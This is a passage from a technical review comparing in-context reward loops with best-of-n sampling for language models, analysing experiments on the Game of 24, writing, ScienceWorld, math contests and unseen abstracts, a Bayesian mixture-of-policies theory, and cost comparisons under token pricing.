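| Creative writing | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1's own coherence score | preferred in 93.8% of comparisons | preferred in 6.2% |
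| ScienceWorld | GPT-4.1 mini | the simulation | about 20% better than the baselines | one of the baselines |

### The Game of 24

The Game of 24 result is the hardest to explain by extra attempts alone. Both methods made 50 attempts per puzzle, and both scores count a puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct, since best-of-n picked its answer with a true checker. The loop solved 90% of puzzles and best-of-n solved 49%, so out of every 100 puzzles, the loop must have solved at least 41 of the 51 that best-of-n missed. Noise is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

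The gain can't come from outside information, because GPT-4.1 produced the rewards itself. Song and colleagues explain it with the common hypothesis that judging an answer is easier than producing one, and they expect self-scored rewards to have a lower ceiling than external ones. The history they print for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13 fits this explanation. GPT-4.1 chose bad steps in all three attempts but rated every step correctly. In one attempt, for example, it reached 6, 9 and 13 and correctly rated them as still able to make 24, as 6 × (13 − 9), but its next step made 24 impossible.

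On this explanation, the loop transfers knowledge from the model as judge to the model as player. One could call that learning, since the policy changes in response to rewards. But a search could also use the same ratings without putting old attempts in the prompt. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method that Song and colleagues cite as a form of search, does roughly this by proposing several next steps, rating them and continuing from the best. It isn't among their baselines for this task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from reading the history or just from having the ratings. The ratings also require extra model calls. If rating each of the three steps takes one call, 50 attempts need 150 rating calls, while best-of-n with a program as its checker needs none.

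A second weakness is the baseline. A single short attempt solved 6% of the puzzles. When Song and colleagues instead asked GPT-4.1 for one long response, in which it could notice a wrong solution and try again, it solved 47%. That is close to the 49% solved by 50 independent attempts. Those attempts almost certainly used the short format, since its prompt tells the model not to try again within a response. Fifty independent long responses would have been a much stronger baseline, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The 41-point gap is therefore good evidence that the loop helps a model that isn't allowed to reconsider within an attempt. It is unclear how much of the gap would remain for a model that reasons at length before answering.

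### Writing and ScienceWorld

The writing task was to produce a coherent four-paragraph story, with each paragraph ending in a given, randomly chosen sentence. After each attempt, GPT-4.1 compared the story's coherence with that of a fixed paragraph about a quiet morning and scored the story from 1 to 10. For the final evaluation on 100 problems, Song and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model chooses the better of two responses. They used its length-controlled version, which corrects for such judges' tendency to prefer longer texts.

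Each comparison set the loop's 50th attempt against the highest-scoring of 50 best-of-n drafts. The loop's 93.8% win rate shows that the model's policy had changed a good deal, but it is weaker evidence about the role of the rewards. Song and colleagues also ran Reflexion, a method in which the model writes a reflection on each attempt and sees recent reflections in its next prompt, but not the earlier attempts or their scores. The loop beat Reflexion in only 59.5% of comparisons. The best of 50 drafts may also be a weak baseline here, because a whole-number scale from 1 to 10 will often give several drafts the same top score.

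The loop won 86.3% of comparisons against Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own response in words and then revises it. Self-Refine initially matched the loop on coherence scores. Over another 50 attempts, the loop kept improving, while Self-Refine levelled off and then declined, probably because its context had become so long.

In ScienceWorld the reward comes from the simulation, so the loop receives information that the model couldn't have produced by itself. Song and colleagues ran all 30 tasks and report that, after enough attempts, the loop outperformed the baselines, including best-of-n, by about 20%. However, the history contains every action and the simulation's response as well as the rewards. Even a failed episode therefore shows the model which commands the simulation rejects and which objects are in which room, while an independent attempt has to discover this again.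 Later episodes could go better because of this information about the environment, which isn't necessarily learning from reward.

Song and colleagues also compared the methods on ScienceWorld by money spent on model calls, since the loop's growing prompt makes each attempt more expensive than the last. They report that the loop's score rose faster than the baselines' per dollar as well as per attempt. They show this as a curve and don't state the amounts in the text, so it is strong evidence that the loop improves faster per dollar on this benchmark, but not of how much faster.

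### Mathematics competitions

For mathematics, Song and colleagues used problems from AIME, an American invitational exam for strong school students, and HMMT, a harder tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. They tested three open models, one of them with and without its long reasoning mode. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and contest | Single attempt | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Loop |
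|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 9.1 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 22.5 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, HMMT | 52.0 | 56.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, AIME | 66.6 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, HMMT | 8.5 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, AIME | 17.6 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Phi-4, HMMT | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Phi-4, AIME | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

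The table has no column for best-of-n, so it can't separate the effect of the history from the effect of more attempts. Repeated sampling could easily produce the gains of 10 to 25 points over a single attempt. On the Game of 24, independent attempts raised GPT-4.1's score from 6% to 49%. Most of the scores in the table are multiples of 3.33, which suggests 30 problems per contest, so a three-point lead means one extra problem solved. The loop has a clear advantage over the other two methods for Llama 4 Maverick and for Qwen3-32B on HMMT, but not for Phi-4. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, the loop ties with Reflexion on HMMT and trails Self-Refine on AIME. Reasoning at length is now normal for models, so these two weaker results deserve extra weight.

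The source of the reward is also a problem. Song and colleagues used a separate reward model, which they write gives a denser signal than a program that checks answers against the reference. If the reward model sees the reference answer, as that comparison suggests, its scores indicate whether each earlier answer was right. The language model can then rule out wrong answers one by one, which is useful but does not require a better understanding of the problem. Best-of-n with the same reward model would have the same information, so it would be the right control.

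Song and colleagues point out that a reward from this model takes about a thousand times less computation than the long written criticism in Self-Refine and Reflexion, which were allowed nearly twice the budget. This is a good reason to use numerical rewards instead of written criticism, but it doesn't show an advantage over independent sampling, which needs no written criticism either.

Another experiment with Qwen3-32B varied how much history fits in the prompt. On AIME, the loop solved 40.0% of problems with 8,000 tokens, 43.3% with 16,000 and 46.7% with 32,000. We would expect this trend if the model learns from reward in context, but each increase is only one more problem solved, and Self-Refine tied with the loop at 16,000 tokens.

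### Taking the loop apart

Song and colleagues tested which parts of the loop matter by changing one at a time on the Game of 24, the writing task and ScienceWorld:

- Zero rewards: every reward in the prompt becomes 0.
- Short history: the prompt contains only the last three attempts.
- Exploration only: the prompt asks for something different every time and shows no rewards.
- Exploitation only: the prompt asks for a higher reward every time and shows the rewards.
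- No instruction: the prompt contains the history and rewards but doesn't tell the model what to do with them.

The two full versions and the exploitation-only version gave the best results. Performance fell when the history was short or the reward was missing. The success of the exploitation-only version suggests that the model doesn't need an instruction to explore, perhaps because random word choice and the record of failures already produce enough variety.

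Song and colleagues draw their strongest conclusion from the exploration-only condition, which had significantly lower best-so-far scores than the full method. They argue from this result that the loop's gains don't come from producing varied responses and keeping the best, as in best-of-n. The comparison is evidence that variety isn't the whole explanation, but exploration only differs from best-of-n because the model is instructed to make every step different from every earlier one. It therefore isn't allowed to reuse a good first step with a better second one. In the Game of 24, the instruction can't be followed for all 50 attempts, because there are at most 36 different first steps. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows at most six results (one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients).

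The zero-reward test addresses the question more directly, because the model still sees its earlier attempts. But the zeros can give the model false information. On the scale for the Game of 24, a 0 means that the remaining numbers can't make 24, so the prompt would wrongly mark sound steps as dead ends. Some of the drop could come from this rather than from the loss of true rewards. Omitting the rewards and changing nothing else would separate these effects. So would shuffling the real rewards among the attempts, which would show whether the model uses the link between each attempt and its score.

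### Attention to reward labels

Song and colleagues looked for a different kind of evidence, inside the network. They tested whether the attention heads in Qwen3-32B, which control how much the model draws on each earlier word when it writes the next one, respond to rewards. For each of 100 writing problems, they put five earlier attempts in the prompt and replaced the real rewards with a 1 or a 10 at random. They then made a second prompt with the same attempts, all labelled 1, and measured how much each head's attention to an attempt changed between the two prompts.

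Of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, 597 showed a statistically significant correlation between the change in attention and the label, while chance alone would produce about 102. Of these 597, 249 attended more to attempts labelled 10 and 348 to attempts labelled 1. Song and colleagues see a parallel with reinforcement learning, which learns from failures as well as successes.

Because only the labels differed between the prompts, the experiment shows that they affect how the model processes its history. It doesn't show that this effect improves the next response, since the labels were random and carried no information about quality. Only the attempts labelled 10 changed between the two prompts, so a head that responds to any altered or unusual label would correlate with the reward even if it made no use of the number's meaning. Repeating the test with meaningless labels, such as two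 colours, would show how many of the 597 heads respond specifically to reward.

### Abstracts the model had never seen

Song and colleagues designed one experiment to separate learning from search. They took 30 scientific papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended, gave the model only the titles, and asked it to reproduce each abstract as fully as possible. The reward and the final measure were both ROUGE-recall, the share of words (or short word sequences) in the real abstract that also appear in the model's version.

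Choosing the best of 1,024 independent abstracts gave a score of 0.44. Self-Refine reached 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46, and both levelled off early. The loop kept improving for 200 rounds and reached 0.59. Song and colleagues argue that the loop must have learned from the external reward, because the model had never seen these abstracts and so couldn't have found them by searching its own knowledge.

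Part of this argument is sound, because the loop can get more information about the target than best-of-1,024 can. Best-of-1,024 uses the real abstract only to pick one of 1,024 finished texts, which provides at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information about the target, however good the reward is. The loop receives a new score in every round and can use each one to write the next abstract, so even if a score carried only one useful bit, 200 rounds would supply up to 200 bits. The loop also made less than a fifth as many attempts, but it had to read far more text. If the whole history stays in the prompt, 200 rounds involve rereading earlier abstracts 19,900 times in total.

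It is less clear what the loop learned, because ROUGE-recall doesn't penalise extra words. Suppose the real abstract contains the words *sparse*, *graph*, *noise* and *bound*, and the model's version contains only the first two. Its recall on these four words is 0.5. If the model adds a sentence that mentions noise, privacy, fairness and robotics, recall rises to 0.75, although three of the four additions are wrong. A longer abstract can therefore score higher without being more accurate. Song and colleagues controlled for length in the writing task, but for this experiment they mention neither a length limit nor a measure of precision, the share of the model's words that are correct.

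If the abstracts did grow longer, the model may still have learned from the reward that longer texts score better. Best-of-n can't do this, because the model makes each attempt without seeing the others' scores. But a gain from length would undermine the claim that the loop recovers unseen content. If the score counts single words, the rise from 0.44 to 0.59 is about 30 more matching words for a 200-word abstract. Padding with the field's usual vocabulary could plausibly supply a good part of that.

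It is also debatable whether climbing such a score is learning or guided search. Song and colleagues define search as sampling and selecting from what the model already knows, so they count any use of an external reward to go beyond that as learning. This definition is broad. A simple program could eventually raise the score by changing one word at a time and keeping each change that helped, yet few people would say that it had learned about the paper. Search and learning are hard to tell apart on this task because each title has only one target and the loop ends when an attempt gets close to it. In Dark Room, by contrast, the agent learns where the goal is and can then walk to it from anywhere in the room.

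A more convincing test would cap the length and report precision as well as recall. It would also include the simple program as a baseline, with the language model proposing the changes but never seeing the scores. If the loop still gained more from each score than that baseline, it would be using the rewards to decide what to change, which is much closer to what reinforcement learning calls credit assignment (working out which actions earned the reward). The experiment couldn't show whether anything the model worked out for one paper would help it with the next, because the loop keeps a history only for the current task.

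## The case that context selects among policies the model already has

Like Song and colleagues, proponents of the third position hold that the history changes the policy, but they think the model already had the better policy. On this view, a language model has learned many ways of answering from its training text. With no earlier attempts in the prompt, it draws on a mixture in which the good ones may be rare. Adding earlier attempts changes how often it uses each one, so the loop searches among things the model could already do. The loop can still need far fewer attempts than independent sampling, because it can look for a good way of answering before it looks for the right answer.

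The idea comes from a Bayesian account of in-context learning that Xie and colleagues published in 2021. In-context learning means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, after *sea → mer* and *dog → chien*, a model continues *house →* with *maison*. Xie and colleagues explained this as inference about what kind of document the prompt belongs to. A document tends to keep to one subject and style, so predicting its next word well requires estimating what kind of document it is. The two examples make a French vocabulary list far more probable than a novel. The model had already learned the French words, and the examples only narrowed down which of its abilities to use.

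### A weighted mixture of policies

Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, apply this idea to repeated attempts at one problem. They assume that each training document contains a problem x followed by a series of answers from a single source, with no rewards. Each source τ contributes a share p(τ) of the documents and has its own policy π_τ(a | x), the probability that it gives answer a. For example, one source might write short answers and another long, vivid explanations.

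They also assume that the model has learned this distribution perfectly. Given a problem and a history h of earlier answers, its next answer then follows

π(a | h) = Σ w(τ | h) π_τ(a | x),

summed over all sources. The weight w(τ | h) is the probability that source τ wrote the answers in h. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(τ) multiplied by the probability that τ would have written every one of those answers. If the history is empty, the weights are just the shares p(τ).

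Take an invented case with two sources and a problem that has one right answer. Policy A has weight 0.99 and gives the right answer with probability 0.0001. Policy B has weight 0.01 and gives it with probability 0.1. A might start calculating at once, while B looks for a symmetry in the problem first. With a blank prompt, an attempt succeeds with probability

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0011,

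so the first success takes about 910 attempts on average. If the prompt makes it certain that the source is B, it takes 10.

Nearly all the successes of independent sampling come from B. For each one, the model has to use B, which happens once in 100 attempts, and B has to succeed in that same attempt, which happens once in 10, so a success with B takes about 1,000 attempts. A loop can get these one after the other. It needs about 100 attempts to see B once and then about 10 more to succeed with it, or about 110 in total.

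The attempt by B and the 99 or so before it may all have failed, so this only works if a failed attempt by B gets a higher reward than a failed attempt by A. The reward could, for example, give partial credit for a sound first step.

### The number of attempts each method needs

To compare best-of-n with the loop in general, Yu and colleagues need a measure of how rarely a policy produces good answers. Let π* be a target policy that gives good answers. The coverage coefficient is

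C = the average of π*(a | x) / π(a | x) over answers a drawn from π*.

Yu and colleagues call C coverage, but it is unrelated to the share of problems solved, and a larger value is worse. If the target policy always gives the one right answer, C is 1 divided by the model's chance of giving that answer. In the example, C is 910 for the blank prompt and 10 for B alone.

A second measure, M, allows for a small error ε. It is the smallest number for which the sum of max{0, π*(a | x) − M π(a | x)} over all answers is at most ε, so multiplying the model's probabilities by M covers all but a fraction ε of the target's probability. Yu and colleagues adapt a result from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) to show that best-of-n needs about M × log(1/ε) attempts to bring its average reward within 2ε of the target's. With fewer than M attempts, no method that draws every attempt from the same prompt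 can guarantee a reward within ε of the target's.

For ε = 0.05, M in the example is 0.95 × 910, or about 864, and log(1/ε) is about 3, so best-of-n needs roughly 2,600 attempts. This agrees with the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives a 94% chance of at least one success in 2,600 attempts.

Yu and colleagues then prove a lower bound for every sequential method. Whatever the history contains, the model's chance of giving the right answer is a weighted average of the sources' chances, so it can't exceed the best source's chance. The probability of finding the right answer in n attempts is therefore at most n times the best source's chance. This means a sequential method can't guarantee a reward within ε in fewer than M attempts, where M is now calculated for the best single source instead of the blend. In the example, this M is 9.5. It is never larger than the blend's M, and it is smaller unless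 all the sources have the same policy.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two bounds that best-of-n is inherently suboptimal. But the minimum of 9.5 attempts doesn't include the attempts needed to find out which source is best. The proof shows that a loop could do better than best-of-n. It doesn't show how much of the gap any real loop can close.

The same argument implies that the model can't do better than the best policy it already has. In the example, no history can raise the chance of success above 0.1 per attempt, and a problem that none of the sources can solve stays unsolved however long the loop runs. The third position differs here from the claim that models learn from reward, because a learner should be able to do better than the best policy it started with. Song and colleagues looked for such a case in their test with unseen abstracts.

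However, the ceiling depends on what counts as a policy. In Yu and colleagues' model, a source sees only the problem and never reacts to its own earlier answers. If the mixture also contains sources that react, such as forum threads where people fix a program, their policies depend on the history, and choosing one means choosing a way of learning. With enough of these sources, the third position becomes the second, so the two differ only if the policies in the mixture are fixed.

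### Keeping only high-scoring answers

Yu and colleagues' own method, reward-filtered sequential best-of-n, is a loop that shows the model only its good answers:

1. Put the problem alone in the prompt.
2. Draw an answer and score it.
3. If the score is at least a threshold γ, add the answer to the prompt. Otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then return the answer with the highest score.

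The prompt doesn't include the scores. The reward only determines which answers are added to it, and the model continues the series as it would any document. A variant with a burn-in period samples answers from the problem alone until m have passed the filter, then adds them to the prompt.

In the example, suppose that the filter keeps all of B's failures and none of A's, and that each kept answer is R times as probable under B as under A. After k kept answers, B's weight is Rᵏ / (Rᵏ + 99), so the next attempt by B takes 1 + 99/Rᵏ draws on average. Each attempt by B fails with probability 0.9. Adding up the draws, and ignoring A's rare successes, gives an expected total of

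10 + 99 / (1 − 0.9/R).

This takes 190 attempts for R = 2, 119 for R = 10 and 109 for R = 1,000, compared with 910 for independent sampling. Even kept answers that are weak evidence for B save most of the attempts, because finding B the first time takes about 100 draws whatever R is.

The general guarantee needs a similar assumption. Any answer that scores above the threshold must be at least e^Δ times as probable under the best source as under any other, where Δ is a positive margin (the logarithm of R in the example). Yu and colleagues set m, the number of kept answers to wait for, at log[1/(ε p)] / Δ, where p is the best source's share. Let n̄ be m divided by the chance that an answer to the plain problem passes the filter, which is roughly how long the burn-in lasts. If M for the blend is no larger than n̄, the filtered loop has the same guarantee as best-of-n. If M is larger, the loop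 needs, up to logarithmic factors,

M(best) + √(n̄ × (M(blend) − M(best))) attempts.

With R = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, m is about 1.1 and n̄ is about 110. The formula gives about 316 attempts, which is much looser than the direct count of 109. The corresponding figure for best-of-n is 864, before including its own logarithmic factor. A further result would cut the requirement by a factor of 100 in this example, but only if ε were below about 0.0014, which is far stricter than 0.05. In all these results, the filter has its largest advantage when the best source is rare but easy to tell apart from the others. On easy problems, best-of-n finishes before the loop has collected anything useful.

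The assumption about high-scoring answers fails if the reward model favors the wrong qualities. If it overrates long, confident solutions, for example, the filter would collect them, and their presence in the context would raise the weight of whichever source writes that way, whether or not its answers are correct. Yu and colleagues warn that their loop can amplify such errors.

### Pass/fail rewards and unfiltered failures

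With a pass/fail reward, the filter has nothing to keep until an attempt passes, and by then the problem is solved. Until then, the prompts contain no earlier attempts, so the loop is identical to best-of-n and takes the same 910 attempts in the example. Yu and colleagues' formula gives the same result. If only the right answer passes the filter, n̄ rises to about 1,000, which is above 864, so the guarantee is the same as for best-of-n. On this account, a test suite can't speed up the search if it reports only whether all tests passed, but it might if it reports how many passed.

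Leaving out the filter is worse, because the model treats every earlier answer as a sample from the source it should continue, and the first answers almost always come from A. If a failed answer by A is ten times as probable under A as under B, one such answer in the prompt lowers B's weight from 0.01 to 0.001 and the next attempt's chance of success from 0.0011 to 0.0002. After three such answers, the chance is close to the 0.0001 expected under A alone, and a success takes about 10,000 attempts.

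This damage doesn't appear in the average last-attempt score. About one loop in 100 starts with an answer by B and then tends to stay with B, and the high success rate of these loops makes up for the low rate of the others. Averaged over many loops, every attempt still succeeds with probability 0.0011. But the chance of at least one success falls sharply. In the extreme case, where the first answer fixes the source for good, only about 10% of loops succeed at least once in 910 attempts, compared with 63% for independent sampling. A flat last-attempt curve therefore doesn't prove that the history has no effect. Experiments that measure anchoring directly are a better guide to its strength in real models.

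Song and colleagues' results are hard to fit into this version of the theory. Their loop shows the model nearly all its failures, yet the model solved far more Game of 24 puzzles this way than in 50 independent attempts. It also did worse when they replaced the rewards with zeros. If the documents in the mixture contained no rewards, the model could not interpret a score, true or false. A defender of the third position can add documents with scored attempts to the mixture, such as marked exams or reviewed code, so that a low score becomes evidence for trying another approach. This would account for the results but make the theory harder to refute.

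### Experiments on mathematics and science questions

Yu and colleagues tested the filter on two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B-Thinking. They used 500 problems from MATH, 198 expert-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and 30 each from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. A separate eight-billion-parameter reward model rated the reasoning in each solution and gave it an overall score from 0 to 1.

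Yu and colleagues compared the filtered loop with best-of-n and with an unfiltered loop that adds every answer to the prompt. All three methods generated the same number of answers. Both loops kept at most three earlier answers in the prompt and dropped the oldest to make room. Each result is an average over five runs.

The filtered loop consistently beat best-of-n with both models. On MATH and AIME 2024, its lead held or grew as the budget increased. On GPQA-Diamond, AMC and AIME 2025, the other methods gradually caught up, which Yu and colleagues attribute to all the methods nearing the limit of what the model can do. The unfiltered loop was less stable than the filtered one at large budgets on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2025. The AMC and AIME sets are small, so the MATH results deserve the most weight.

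Several variations used the 4B model on MATH:

| What Yu and colleagues varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Threshold γ | 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97 were nearly equal and best; accuracy dropped noticeably at 0.90 and 0.99 |
| Rule for keeping answers | The threshold beat keeping the three highest-scoring answers so far, most clearly at small budgets |
| Reward model | With one that ignores intermediate steps, the filtered loop still came first, but its accuracy fell slightly at large budgets |
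| Difficulty, with 128 answers per problem | The filtered loop led at all five levels; the unfiltered loop trailed best-of-n slightly at levels 1–3 and clearly beat it at levels 4–5 |

The results for the threshold fit the theory. At 0.99, almost no answer passes and the loop becomes best-of-n, while at 0.90 poor answers get into the prompt. Keeping the top three works less well because on a hard problem all three may be wrong, and the prompt then steers the model towards repeating them. An absolute threshold leaves the prompt empty in that case. But any theory in which good examples help a model more than bad ones would predict the same pattern, so these results are better evidence for the method than for the mixture.

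The breakdown by difficulty is evidence against the simplest form of the mixture. A history of unfiltered answers contains more wrong ones on hard problems, so the theory predicts that the unfiltered loop should do worst there. But it did better than best-of-n on exactly those problems, possibly because a wrong solution often contains correct steps that the next attempt can reuse, as in the Game of 24. Sources that never react to earlier answers can't reuse those steps.

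### High-scoring examples from other problems

If the hard part is finding the right policy, an obvious shortcut is to give the model evidence for it before the first attempt. Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026) propose a method of this kind in *Best-of-Better-N*. Choosing among a model's answers doesn't help if it almost never produces a good one, so their method first retrieves high-reward examples relevant to the question and has the same model rewrite them in the format and style of the target task. The rewritten examples go into the prompt, and the model then draws N answers, as in best-of-n.

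Under the mixture model, the rewriting might matter because an example's style, like its method, is evidence about its source. A good solution in an unsuitable style could therefore raise the weight of the wrong policy. In the two-policy case, a few suitable examples of B's approach would eliminate the 100 or so draws needed to find B, leaving about 10.

Lei and colleagues tested the method with several models on mathematical reasoning and on safety alignment, which concerns how models respond to harmful requests. They report that it performs better at the same N and needs a smaller N to reach the same performance. But N doesn't include the work of collecting and rewriting the examples. The gain also doesn't show that the examples only selected among existing policies, because an example from another problem may contain a technique that the model hardly knew and could be learning from the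 prompt. The model's own attempts don't affect the prompt, so *Best-of-Better-N* tests what good examples do, not whether a loop can find them.

### Tests of the Bayesian assumption

Yu and colleagues' proofs assume that the model updates its weights exactly as Bayes' rule requires. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested this kind of assumption on decision-pretrained transformers, which are built to learn from reward in context. These networks are trained on many tasks to predict each task's best action from a series of actions and rewards, whereas algorithm distillation trains a network to predict the next step of another agent's learning. The actions in the series can come from any policy, even a random one. After training, the network's parameters stay frozen, and it has to choose good actions in a new task using the actions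 and rewards in its context.

Earlier theory showed that, with unlimited training data and a flexible enough network, this training produces a posterior sampler. The standard example is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's average payoff. In each round it draws one guess per arm from these distributions, pulls the arm with the highest guess, and updates that arm's distribution with the result. It still tries arms that might be good, but less often as evidence against them builds up.

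Chen and colleagues define a posterior sampler more generally, as a policy that averages over possible situations θ, weighting what it would do in each by the probability of θ given the context. This is the same formula as Yu and colleagues' mixture, with situations in place of sources. Every such sampler must meet two conditions, given standard assumptions about how the rewards arise:

- **Sufficient-statistic invariance.** Two contexts that carry the same evidence must lead to the same action probabilities. If each arm pays either 1 or 0, only the numbers of wins and losses per arm matter, so changing the order of the pulls should change nothing. If payoffs vary around an average with a known spread, payoffs of 0.2 and 0.8 from an arm should count the same as two payoffs of 0.5.
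- **The martingale property.** If the network invents its own future actions and rewards and adds them to the context, its action probabilities may change in any single continuation, but on average they must stay where they were. The unfiltered loop has this property in the two-policy case: if one answer settles the question, B's weight goes to 1 in one loop out of 100 and to 0 in the rest, which averages 0.01, the weight it started with.

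The original network predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that also predict rewards. For the first condition, they changed the context without changing the evidence, compared each action's probability before and after, and tested whether the average difference was zero. Averaging keeps random noise from causing a rejection.

All three networks consistently violated the first condition on slot machines with pass/fail payoffs, varying payoffs, and payoffs that depend on features of the arms. The two variants also violated the martingale property. This held across context lengths, whether the networks collected their own data or received a fixed set. The violations remained even where performance closely tracked Thompson sampling, and forcing the networks to ignore the order of the context did not remove them. A policy can therefore choose about as well as a Bayesian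 one without following Bayes' rule.

These networks are transformers trained on bandits, so the result carries over to language models only by analogy. But Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral violate the martingale property when they learn from examples in the prompt. Those models are now old. A hypothesis test also shows only that a deviation is systematic, and it may still be small. The performance close to Thompson sampling suggests that the deviations do little harm in some settings.

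Yu and colleagues' method can still work despite this, since it only needs high-scoring answers in the prompt to make similar answers more likely. Their ceiling on the chance of success is less secure, because its proof assumes that the model's policy is always an exact weighted average of fixed policies. If that assumption is false, the proof doesn't rule out a history that raises the chance of success above that of the best fixed policy or lowers it below that of the worst.

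*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) explains in-context learning without relying on Bayesian selection. It proves that a transformer's attention layers can combine earlier answers in proportion to their scores, much like REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions with high rewards more probable. The proof constructs particular weights, so it shows that a transformer could work this way, but not that pretrained models do.

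Both accounts predict that the next answer will resemble the high-scoring ones, so their predictions are often the same. They differ when the scores change but the answers don't. This has no effect in Yu and colleagues' mixture, but in Kaneko and Baldwin's account it shifts the next answer towards the earlier answers that now have high scores. Song and colleagues changed the scores in this way, but they measured where the model's attention went, not what it wrote next.

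## What counts as equal compute

A loop is worth running only if it beats independent sampling with the same compute, whether the model learns something new from the history or the history only brings out a policy it already had. Researchers measure compute in different units, and the choice of unit can change which method wins. The hypothetical loop from the discussion of extra attempts has an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, while 50 independent attempts with a 2% chance each have a 64% chance of at least one success. The loop wins when both methods get the same number of attempts, but it may tie or lose when both get the same amount of money.

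Attempts are the easiest unit to count. Song and colleagues used them for most of their comparisons, but on ScienceWorld they also compared monetary cost. Counting output tokens accounts for attempts of different lengths, but neither unit includes the text that the loop rereads. Counting all tokens includes that text but gives equal weight to reading and writing a token. Reading is more efficient because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write its answer one token after another. Comparing by monetary cost reflects this difference, since providers charge less for input than for output.

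### The price of a full history

Suppose that every attempt is 1,000 tokens long and the loop carries its full history forward. To keep the arithmetic short, ignore the task prompt and the few tokens taken up by the scores. The first attempt has nothing to reread, the second rereads 1,000 tokens and the fiftieth rereads 49,000. In total the loop rereads

1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1,225,000 tokens

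in order to write 50,000.

If an output token costs as much as five input tokens, the 50,000 written tokens cost as much as 250,000 input tokens. Rereading brings the total to 1,475,000. An independent attempt costs as much as 5,000 input tokens, so the loop costs as much as 295 independent attempts. Most providers now discount cached input, which is text at the start of a prompt that their servers have recently processed and stored. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal input price, the total falls to 372,500, the cost of about 74 attempts.

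For n attempts of equal length, the price of the loop buys

n + c × n(n − 1) / (2q)

independent attempts, where q is the price of output divided by the price of input, and c is the price of a reread token divided by the normal input price. The length of an attempt cancels out. The second term grows with the square of n, so the history is cheap in a short loop and expensive in a long one. With q = 5 and no caching, ten attempts cost as much as 19 independent ones, and 200 cost as much as 4,180. In Song and colleagues' experiment with unseen abstracts, the loop ran for 200 rounds and best-of-n got 1,024 attempts. At these price ratios, best-of-n had about a quarter of the loop's budget without caching, but 1.7 times its budget if rereading cost a tenth.

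The table applies the example to the hypothetical loop, which succeeds with probability 82% whatever the unit.

| Unit held equal | Independent attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, output tokens or reward evaluations | 50 | 64% |
| Money, rereading at a tenth of the input price | 74 | 78% |
| Money, rereading at the full input price | 295 | 99.7% |
| All tokens, read or written | 1,275 | over 99.9% |

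These price ratios are realistic. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed output at five times the price of input for all its Claude models. Reading from the cache cost a tenth of the input price on most of them, a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.1. But the example leaves out the charge for storing each attempt in the cache the first time a prompt includes it. This charge is 1.25 times the input price if the cache lasts five minutes, and it applies to 49,000 of the tokens the loop rereads. With it included, the loop costs as much as 85 independent attempts on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 74 on Opus 5.5 and 68 on Fable 5.1. On Sonnet 5.5, the hypothetical loop and independent sampling therefore tie at 82%.

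The comparison also depends on scoring time and batch discounts. If scoring an attempt takes longer than five minutes, the loop needs the one-hour cache. Writing to that cache costs twice the input price, which raises the figure for Sonnet 5.5 from 85 to 93. If scoring takes more than an hour, the cache expires and the figure goes back to 295. Anthropic halves the price of requests sent in batches for later processing. Independent attempts can all go into one batch, but a loop would have to wait for a new batch at every step. With this discount, the loop's price on Sonnet 5.5 buys 171 independent attempts, which together succeed with probability 97%.

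The example is less favourable to the loop than many real tasks, because it assumes that everything the model writes goes into the next prompt. Current models often reason at length before giving a short answer, and the loop can keep only the answer. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens and only 1,000 of them go into the history, the 50-attempt loop costs as much as 74 independent attempts without caching, and about 53 with Sonnet 5.5's caching. A long task prompt also makes the loop relatively cheaper, because both methods include it in every attempt.

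### Time and experiments

Matching the two methods by elapsed time favours independent sampling, because a loop has to finish and score each attempt before it can start the next. If an attempt takes one minute, a loop needs at least 50 minutes to make 50 attempts, while 50 independent attempts can finish in about one minute if the provider runs them all at once. A user who can run ten attempts at a time could make 500 independent attempts while the loop makes 50. This advantage shrinks if scoring is the bottleneck, for example when only one machine can run the tests.

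The number of reward evaluations is the right unit when each one is expensive. That number hardly matters for programming contests, where evaluations are quick. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, ran candidate programs on example tests 3,959 times in 14 minutes, using four parallel workers. If each evaluation is instead a laboratory experiment costing $100, 50 experiments cost $5,000, whichever method proposes them. At Sonnet 5.5's prices, the loop's tokens cost $0.86 with caching and $2.95 without, so rereading the history adds almost nothing to the total. Equal compute then means 50 experiments for each method, and the hypothetical loop beats independent sampling by 82% to 64%. Even a small benefit from the history can be worth the token cost, provided there is time to run the experiments one after another.

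### Stopping, scoring and selection

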